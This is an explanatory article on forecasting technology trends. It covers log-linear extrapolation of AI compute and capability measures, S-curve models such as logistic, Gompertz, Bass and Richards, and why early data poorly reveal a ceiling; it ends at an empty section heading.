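# Technology forecasting beyond straight-line extrapolation: S-curves, interacting trends and structural breaks

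## Trend lines, logarithmic scales and where they fail

Technology forecasting means estimating how the performance, cost or use of a technology will change. The most common method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots past measurements against time, draws a line through them and extends it to read off future values. For a technology that improves quickly, forecasters usually use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on this scale, called a log-linear trend, means exponential growth at a constant rate. Many of the best-known charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) show log-linear trends, and anyone who extends them assumes that the growth rate will hold.

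Other methods drop that assumption. Forecasters fit S-curves, in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling. They model trends that drive or limit one another, and they test for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend's level or slope that the old equation does not explain. All of these methods start from the straight line, so it helps to know how one is constructed.

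### Making a trend forecast

The forecaster chooses a measure, decides whether to transform it, fits a line and extends the line past the last measurement. Choosing a measure includes choosing what to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and abilities of AI systems, follows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a fivefold annual growth rate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* covers a wider class of notable models from 2010 to May 2024 and gives a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. The two figures are compatible because they describe different sets of models over different years.

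The transformation matters much more. For example, we can fit a line to the first five values of an invented series that starts at 1 and doubles every year. We use least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the data.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | |
| Line on an ordinary scale | −1.0 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 27.8 |
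| Line on a logarithmic scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 |

Four years past the data, the forecasts differ by a factor of nine. The ordinary line could look reasonable to someone who had only the five points, since it accounts for 87% of their variance. However, the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which shows that they follow a curve. The line also gives a negative value for year 0. Real measurements scatter, and over a short period the scatter can hide the pattern in the errors.

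The logarithmic line has the equation

$$\log y = a + bt$$

where $y$ is the measure, $t$ is time and $b$ is the slope. The quantity doubles when $\log y$ rises by $\log 2$, and at slope $b$ that takes a time

$$T = \frac{\log 2}{b}.$$

The doubling time of a straight line on a logarithmic scale is 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, divided by the line's slope. Because the slope is constant, the doubling time is the same at every point of the line. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is a slope of 0.7 in base-10 logarithms. Dividing 0.301 by 0.7 gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, which matches the figure on Epoch AI's dashboard.

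Taking logarithms also changes how much each error affects the fit. On an ordinary scale, the fit depends mostly on the largest values, because their misses are largest in absolute terms. On a logarithmic scale, a miss by a factor of two counts the same at the bottom of the series as at the top.

Small uncertainties in the slope compound when a forecaster extends the line. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 4 to 6 times a year (90% interval). Over five years, the low end multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the high end by about 7,800. The slope is even less certain when the series is short. When Epoch AI looked only at notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, its central estimate was 4.4 times a year, close to the long-run figure, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8.

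### Three ways off the line

Those intervals assume that the trend is straight and that only its slope is in doubt. It may not be straight.

Some quantities have a ceiling. For example, a test score cannot go above 100%, so its growth has to slow before it gets there, no matter how fast the underlying technology improves.

One trend can also affect another. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributed about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year appear unlikely, so compute growth will slow unless developers add hardware faster.

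The process that generates the data can also change. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The best scores of reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type.

A one-off change in a trend and the approach to a ceiling can be hard to tell apart from the chart alone. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have given a 36-fold rise, while the later rate gives about sixfold. Epoch AI connects the 2023 surge with the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip, which suggests a one-off change. A forecaster who saw only the chart could just as well have concluded that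 growth was slowing as it neared a ceiling, which would lead to a very different forecast for the following years.

### METR's time horizon

Compute is an input to AI models, whereas the time horizon measures what the models can do. It is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest took people a second or so, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Each model then made about eight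 attempts at every task, each scored as a success or a failure.

For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the task's length in human time. The regression estimates $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. On a chart, $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

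The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average at roughly 0.6 when task length is counted in doublings, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the same equation, $\sigma$ reaches 0.8 at $x = 1.39$. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. With the average slope, it would succeed on about 65% of attempts at 55-minute tasks and reach 80% only at tasks of about 22 minutes.

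A two-hour horizon means that a model is estimated to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve can also differ from the raw success rates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes although it solved around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, because its failure on every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve. The essay counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so a few results could change the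 estimate considerably.

This logistic curve describes one model's probability of success across tasks of different lengths. It flattens near 0% and 100% because probabilities cannot go beyond those limits, and this doesn't show whether AI progress will level off. A logistic curve over time, the usual formula for growth towards a ceiling, has the same shape but plots the level of the technology against the date. METR can therefore consistently use a logistic curve for success across task lengths and a log-linear trend for progress over time.

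After estimating each model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date. They found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because a task suite that is easy for machines would raise every model's horizon by the same factor, shifting the line upwards without changing its slope.

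Noise in the measurements makes it hard to tell whether later models depart from the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That 45-fold rise in 29 months is equivalent to doubling every 5.3 months. Extended to February 2026, the line through those two points reaches 6.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, but the interval of 5 to 66 hours includes the line's 6.6 hours, so the estimate is not clear evidence of acceleration. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities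 are improving rapidly*, have since updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, is a poor basis for a long trend because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one capability score per model. The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark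 $b$ as $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. This is possible because the same models appear on several benchmarks. If models that do well elsewhere fail a benchmark, it must be difficult, and a model that passes it must be very capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that also gives a range for each estimate. Only differences between capability scores are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

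Epoch AI derives a trend by plotting these scores against release dates and keeping only a frontier series of models that beat every earlier model when they were released. Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 in July 2026, is excluded because Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 the month before. Epoch AI keeps separate series for reasoning and older models, so GPT-4.5 counts as a record among the older type although o1 had already passed it. A frontier series tracks the best available system and leaves out the many cheaper models released alongside it. However, the series can never fall, and a lucky measurement can enter it as a record. GPT-5 Pro was included because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, with a 90% interval more than three points wide.

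The ECI trend is a straight line on an ordinary scale but is closer to a log-linear trend than it looks. The index models benchmark performance as a logistic function of capability, so each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The same function explains why scores on a single benchmark often trace an S-curve over time. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Both scores would then flatten while the ECI kept rising in a straight line, so a flattening benchmark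 is weak evidence that capability has stopped growing.

A straight line in the index may not mean steady progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals as degrees Celsius do, and that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need such a scale. The objection does not apply to training compute, since operations can be counted, but it does apply to the other two series. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example of unequal intervals in METR's data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI models as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

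Lewis's argument is a reason not to infer the shape of progress from the shape of the line. It is a weaker objection to forecasting the measure itself, because later data can confirm or refute that forecast whatever the measure means. Epoch AI's line, fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026, reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model released on that date.

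## Logistic growth and other curves with a ceiling

To add a ceiling to a log-linear trend, a forecaster needs a rule for how growth slows as the level approaches the ceiling. In the simplest rule, the proportional growth rate falls linearly as the level rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. This gives the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe population growth.

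### The logistic curve

Written as a differential equation, the rule is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

where $y$ is the level, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the proportional growth rate when $y$ is very small. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling that remains. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity grows at 99% of $r$, halfway up it grows at half of $r$, and at 90% of the ceiling it grows at only a tenth of $r$.

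To solve the equation, we collect the terms in $y$ on one side:

$$\left(\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{K-y}\right)dy = r\,dt$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$\ln\frac{y}{K-y} = r(t-t_m)$$

where $t_m$ is the midpoint, the date at which $y$ is half of $K$ and the logarithm is zero. Rearranging for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}.$$

This is the function $\sigma$ from METR's success curves, multiplied by $K$. The ratio $y/(K-y)$ is the distance covered divided by the distance left, like betting odds. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows exponentially at rate $r$ throughout, even as $y$ levels off.

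The midpoint is also the inflection point, where absolute growth peaks. The curve is symmetric around it, so growth slows after the midpoint at the same pace as it picked up before.

For example, suppose 1% of households own a device today, all households eventually will, and $r$ is 0.5 a year. The odds today are 1 to 99, so the midpoint comes after $\ln 99 / 0.5 = 9.2$ years.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
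|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve (% of households) | 1 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 99.6 |
| Exponential growth at the same $r$ | 1 | 12.2 | 148 | 1,808 | 22,026 |

After five years the two rows are still close. By year 10 the exponential has passed 100%, which is impossible for a share of households.

Forecasters often describe a logistic curve by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Over that stretch the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes

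$$\frac{\ln 81}{r} = \frac{4.39}{r}.$$

In the example, the main climb takes 8.8 years, from year 4.8 to year 13.6. The early doubling time is $\ln 2/r$, or 1.4 years, so the main climb takes about 6.3 times as long as an early doubling. This ratio is the same for every logistic curve.

### The Fisher-Pry transform

Because the odds grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry used this in 1970 to study how new technologies take market share from old ones. If $f = y/K$ is the share of the ceiling reached, then

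$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = r(t-t_m).$$

A forecaster can plot the left-hand side against time and fit a line by least squares. The line has slope $r$ and crosses zero at the midpoint. The transform also puts processes of very different sizes on one chart. *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting* (Kucharavy and De Guio, 2009) gives the example of canals and roads in the United States, which reached about 7,000 km and 6 million km respectively.

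The transform has two practical drawbacks. It magnifies errors near the ends of the curve. A mistake of half a percentage point moves a data point by 0.02 at a share of 50% but by 0.7 at 99%. It also requires a value for the ceiling, $K$. For market shares this is 100%, but for most other quantities the forecaster has to assume one, and a wrong choice bends the line, which can be hard to see early on. If we set the ceiling in the household example at twice its true height, the slope is 0.49 a year over the first five years, almost the correct value, but only 0.08 between years 10 and 20.

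### Gompertz, Bass and Richards curves

The symmetry of the logistic curve is an assumption, and many forecasters prefer curves without it. The **Gompertz curve** is named after the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who in 1825 was studying human mortality:

$$y = K\exp\!\left(-e^{-k(t-t_0)}\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\ln\frac{K}{y}$$

On a Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate shrinks by the same fraction every year from the start. A forecaster who uses this curve for a technology therefore assumes that the technology has no early period of constant exponential growth. The inflection point comes at 37% of the ceiling, and the curve then approaches the ceiling slowly.

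The **Bass curve** starts from the behaviour of buyers. Frank Bass, a marketing analyst, proposed in 1969 that

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(p+q\frac{N}{M}\right)(M-N)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who have adopted a product and $M$ is the number who eventually will. Each remaining person adopts spontaneously at rate $p$, for instance after seeing an advertisement, and by imitation at a rate that rises towards $q$ as more people adopt. Starting from zero adopters, the solution is

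$$N = M\,\frac{1-e^{-(p+q)t}}{1+\frac{q}{p}e^{-(p+q)t}}.$$

In a market of 1,000 people with $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.42$, adoption starts at 30 people a year, all of them adopting spontaneously. When 500 people own the product, adoption is 120 a year, 105 of them through imitation. Adoption peaks slightly earlier, when 46% of the market owns the product. If $p$ is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic one with $r = q$, but then adoption can start only if somebody already owns the product.

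The **Richards curve**, also known as the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, came from the study of animal growth. It adds a shape parameter $\beta$ to the logistic rule:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left[1-\left(\frac{y}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right], \qquad y = \frac{K}{\left(1+e^{-\beta k(t-t_0)}\right)^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the logistic curve. With a smaller $\beta$, growth starts to slow earlier and the final approach to the ceiling takes longer. For example, at 10% of the ceiling, a Richards curve with $\beta = 2/3$ grows at 78% of its initial proportional rate, compared with 90% for the logistic. The inflection point of the curve with $\beta = 2/3$ is at 46% of the ceiling. As $\beta$ approaches zero, with $k$ rescaled to match, the curve becomes the Gompertz. Values of $\beta$ above 1 put the inflection point past the halfway mark.

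These differences have a large effect on forecasts. The curves below all have a ceiling of 100, and we chose their other parameters so that they agree in years 0 and 2.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 99.6 |
| Richards, $\beta = 2/3$ | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 48.7 | 85.9 | 97.3 |
| Gompertz | 1.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 25.0 | 46.7 | 65.9 |

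By year 15 the logistic forecast is twice the Gompertz forecast, even though both use the correct ceiling. When the ceiling is unknown, the Gompertz forecast can instead be far above the logistic. For example, a Gompertz curve that passes through the logistic's values in years 0, 5 and 10 stays within 9% of the logistic over those ten years, but it has a ceiling of about 3,900 and reaches 473 in year 20.

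### Evidence from 120 technologies

Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), provides evidence on which curve real technologies follow. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 time series and kept 120, each of which had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling. They ranged from European monasteries in the twelfth century to household internet access. When Wagenvoort rescaled the series to the same ceiling, initial growth rate and timing, they lay close together, and a Richards curve with $\beta = 2/3$ accounted for 93% of the variance.

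That is a good fit, but the logistic and Gompertz curves also typically explained more than 90% of the variance. Out-of-sample tests, which check a fitted curve against data not used to fit it, are more informative. Wagenvoort cut each series off at a given share of its ceiling, forecast the rest and compared the forecast with what happened. The typical errors, converted from logarithms, were the following factors, where 2 means the forecast was double or half the true value.

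| Share of ceiling reached at the time of the forecast | Richards, $\beta = 2/3$ | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The Richards curve had slightly smaller errors than the logistic throughout, and the Gompertz curve had the smallest errors in every row except the top one. Wagenvoort nevertheless rejects the Gompertz because its early forecasts were far too low, about half the true value when made at 5% of the ceiling, and attributes its good scores to this bias cancelling out noise. That explanation is plausible for forecasts made at 10% of the ceiling, where the Gompertz forecasts were still well below the true value. It doesn't fit forecasts made at the halfway point, where the typical Gompertz forecast was 13% too high and the typical Richards forecast was 35% too high.

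The early growth of technologies provides better evidence against the Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort found no significant change in the growth rate during roughly the first tenth of the climb in 89% of 131 series (the 120 plus 11 energy series). This fits the logistic and Richards curves, which begin almost exponentially. But some of the tests used only five or six data points and would have missed a gradual slowdown.

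Wagenvoort concludes that technology growth is systematically asymmetric, with a slower finish than start, but the evidence in the thesis is weaker than this suggests. When Wagenvoort estimated $\beta$ separately for each technology, the median was 1.28, and just over half of the values were above 1, which implies a faster finish than start. Wagenvoort argues that short, noisy series push the estimates up. But simulated series with a true $\beta$ of 2/3 produced a median estimate of only 0.72, so this bias can explain little of the gap between 2/3 and 1.28. Other checks favoured values near 0.35 and 2/3, and Wagenvoort describes 2/3 as a "pragmatic compromise". It seems safer to conclude that a mildly asymmetric curve forecasts somewhat better on average than a symmetric one, and that individual technologies vary.

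Wagenvoort selected series that had already levelled off, and acknowledges that S-shaped growth is an assumption of the model. The results therefore describe how technologies that have a ceiling approach it, and can't be used to predict whether a technology that is still growing exponentially will level off soon.

### Adoption and performance

Nearly all of the 120 series measure how much of something people used or produced. Adoption should reach a ceiling because a country has only so many households, and each new owner leaves one fewer potential buyer. Forecasters can often estimate this ceiling by counting potential buyers, without looking at the growth curve.

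The ceiling depends on how one defines the market. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published Bass curves for Tesla's cumulative car sales from 2008 to 2020. The Roadster, Model S and Model X each had their own S-curve, and each later model took over as sales of the previous one fell. A forecaster who followed only the Roadster would have found a ceiling that did not apply to the whole company. Markets can also grow. World energy use has risen by about 2% a year since 1960, as Wagenvoort notes, which raises the ceiling for any energy technology.

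Adoption slows as a product runs out of new customers, but this does not explain why technical performance, such as a lamp's light output per watt, would level off. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises the usual case for an S-curve in performance. Progress is slow while engineers solve the initial problems and speeds up as the technology attracts researchers and money. It then slows again, either because the technology reaches limits of size or scale or because firms move their investment elsewhere. The cause matters for a forecast because a slowdown from lost investment can end when the investment returns, while a physical limit is a real ceiling, which engineers can sometimes calculate in advance.

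The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis tested whether performance follows a single smooth S-curve, using 14 technologies from four markets. They found long periods without improvement, broken by sudden jumps. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put it back in the lead. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during the flat period would have concluded that gas discharge had reached its ceiling.

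Sood and James then worked with Tellis and Ji Zhu to turn this pattern into a forecasting model. Their "Step And Wait" model uses the histories of a technology and of others to estimate how large its next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, by holding back the last five years of each series and predicting them from the earlier data. Step And Wait made better predictions than the Bass and Gompertz models, even when the researchers extended those models to use the same additional information. Exponential rules did not generalise either. Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

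The staircase arises partly because the researchers recorded the best product on sale each year, a figure that can rise only when a better product is launched. Series that track the best AI model have steps for the same reason. Such small steps are compatible with a smooth S-curve over several decades, and a five-year test provides little evidence of where that curve would level off. A 20-year stagnation followed by a return to the lead is much harder to reconcile with an S-curve.

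Some forecasters deal with such cases by adding several logistic curves together. Kucharavy and De Guio describe an analysis of US nuclear weapons tests in which a single logistic curve fitted the data poorly and the sum of two fitted well. The first wave grew fastest in 1963 and the second in 1983. However, each extra curve adds three parameters, which is enough to fit almost any new period of growth after it has happened. A forecaster in 1970 would have had data on only the first wave and could not have inferred the second from it.

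### Is logistic growth a natural law?

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) makes the much stronger claim that logistic growth is a natural law, which applies wherever a "species", living or not, can multiply and competes for a limited niche. Modis is a physicist who estimates having fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves. Modis argues that the Soviet Union followed an S-curve better than the United States because it had a clear beginning and a fairly stable mix of peoples, whereas immigration kept changing the United States.

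Those conditions suit adoption, since owners influence others to buy and the number of possible buyers is limited. They suit performance poorly because units of light output, for example, don't reproduce. Modis also accepts another justification, that the data already closely follow a large part of an S-curve, but by then much of the growth the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

According to Modis, the law holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketers asked what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, Modis replied that competitors had done so many times before, so the trend already included such launches. A nuclear war would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast. The "natural circumstances" condition is sensible for any extrapolation, but it makes the law hard to refute,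 because a defender can blame any failure on unnatural circumstances.

Modis acknowledges that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis's own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, despite a correction for this bias. Modis attributes the miss to bad luck and points out that it was within the expected margin of error.

The forecaster also has to decide which quantity fills the niche, the cumulative total or the current level. For a new product, Modis recommends fitting cumulative sales, since the market will eventually fill up. For the internet, which is here to stay, he recommends fitting the current level. Microsoft could be treated either way. If the company is permanent, its annual revenue should rise to a ceiling and stay there. If it is temporary, its cumulative revenue should level off, so its annual revenue must peak and then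 decline. Modis preferred the cumulative version and thought in 2007 that the niche could well be half full, which would have put the peak at about that time. Microsoft's annual revenue has since grown several times over. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different species, and cloud computing arguably changed it that much. But a forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict that change from something other than the revenue data.

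## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

An S-curve forecast is most useful before growth has visibly slowed, but making one at that stage requires a value for the ceiling. Fitting the curve to the growth data rarely gives a reliable value, because a quantity far below its ceiling grows almost exactly as it would if the ceiling were ten times higher.

Consider two logistic curves that start out along the same exponential, $e^{rt}$, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. A logistic curve with this start has the equation

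$$y = \frac{e^{rt}}{1+e^{rt}/K}.$$

| Exponential | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, ceiling 100 | 0.99 | 4.76 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 90.9 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.98 | 19.6 | 90.9 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 5, the curves differ by only 4.5%, so a 5% error in the latest measurement could hide the difference. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate and the starting level, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If we lower the growth rate of the second curve by about 2% and adjust its starting level, it stays within 0.3% of the first while the exponential rises from 1 to 5.

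A parameter is identifiable when different values of it would produce different data. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable in principle, since three perfect measurements determine the whole curve. With noisy early measurements it is only weakly identifiable, because many ceilings fit about equally well, each with its own growth rate and midpoint.

### The damping term

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), by Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), traces the forecasting problem to the factor $1-y/K$ in the logistic equation, which it calls the damping term. Early data contain plenty of information about $r$ but very little about damping. At a level of 5, the curve with a ceiling of 100 grows at 95% of $r$ and the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 at 99.5%. If $r$ is 0.5 a year, those rates are 47.5% and 49.8%. Two readings taken a year apart, each with a 5% error,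 give a growth rate with an error of about seven percentage points, three times the difference between the two rates. Older readings don't help much, because damping was even weaker when they were taken.

After the inflection point the situation reverses. A commenter on *Maths writer/cowritter needed*, Armstrong's request for a co-author, pointed out that Daly and colleagues had measured this in 2018 using Fisher information, which describes how strongly the data respond to a small change in each parameter. Early data are sensitive to the growth rate and hardly at all to the ceiling, and the reverse is true of late data.

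All of this assumes that growth is logistic. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021), Stuart Armstrong argues that this assumption hides the main difficulty. The forecaster's real task is to estimate how strong the damping will become, and fitting the parameters of a logistic curve only answers that question if the damping happens to be logistic. Armstrong writes the damping as a general function $H$ of the share of the ceiling reached, $f = y/K$:

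$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\,\big(1-H(f)\big)$$

Some of Armstrong's choices of $H$ give the following growth rates, as percentages of $r$.

| Damping function | At 10% of the ceiling | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H = f$ (logistic) | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| $H = f^2$ | 99 | 94 | 75 |
| $H = \sqrt{f}$ | 68 | 50 | 29 |
| $H = 0$ up to half the ceiling, then $2f-1$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first three are Richards curves with shape parameters of 1, 2 and ½. The last is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect data from below that point could not show where it levels off.

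Such late damping could occur if a product's first buyers are all enthusiasts and everyone else behaves differently. Early sales would then give no indication of how many others will buy. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an infection spread through two groups containing 10% and 90% of the population. Two quite different combinations of immunity and incubation period produced the same case numbers for 18 days, so a forecaster on day 18 should have made the same forecast for both, but the numbers then diverged sharply.

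These worst cases may be uncommon in technology adoption. The 120 technologies in Wagenvoort's thesis followed roughly similar curves once rescaled, which would be unlikely if damping could take any form. But as the two logistic curves show, the ceiling is hard to estimate even when we know the form of the damping.

Armstrong's argument implies that growth data alone cannot show that a trend is still far from its inflection point. With late damping, growth at 49% of the ceiling looks the same as growth at 1%. One commenter on the essay wrote that data can generally show when a trend has passed its inflection point, but another objected that noisy trends speed up and slow down anyway.

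### How much of the curve is enough

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a single outbreak and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the true inflection point, the fitted curves kept inflecting close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so such a fit puts the ceiling at about twice the current level.

Forecasters have made the same mistake in practice. Since the 1950s, they have repeatedly predicted that world oil production would soon peak, but it kept rising. In a July 2020 paper, Peipei Wang and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in all. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) criticises official solar forecasts and a sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons for the same reason. Sandberg and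 colleagues chose their examples because the forecasts had failed, and the pandemic forecasts also missed later waves and policy failures, so these cases don't show how often S-curve forecasts go wrong.

Simulations with a known ceiling are better evidence, but one by Sandberg and colleagues shows little about how much five early points contribute to an estimate. They took five noisy points from the lower part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate, and they concluded that knowing the growth rate helps. However, they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so their method would have given the correct answer with no data at all.

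In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2025) ran a similar test without such an assumption. Cook generated 16 points at random times from a curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. Cook planned to do this 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve.

| Data reach | Range of fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|
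| 12% of the ceiling | fitting failed |
| 50% | fitting failed |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Adding more points did not fix the failed fits. A reader got much the same result with a method that always returns an answer. With 10,000 points from the early stretch, the growth rate was accurate to within about 10%, but the ceiling remained poorly determined. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier (2020) added noisy points one at a time and found the right curve only once the data had begun to level off.

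Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, are more optimistic. They fitted about 35,000 simulated S-curves and tabulated the expected error in each parameter, given the noise in the data and how much of the curve the data cover. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence.

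Cook's fits failed over the same half of the curve, but the two results can be reconciled. Cook's noise was 5% of the ceiling at every point, which is more than the true value of the earliest points. An error of 10% of each point's own value distorts those early points much less. Cook's ranges also include the most extreme fits, and a program of this kind normally stops at the first failure, so one bad sample in 1,000 may have been enough to stop it.

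A bigger problem with the rule is that the forecaster needs to know whether the data cover half of the curve. Modis later restated the rule in terms of half of the fitted curve, but early fits tend to place the inflection point near the present. A forecaster with data for only a tenth of the true curve could therefore believe the rule applies. The data themselves can be just as uncertain. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the original figures had changed by up to 80%.

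### Correcting fits that come out too low

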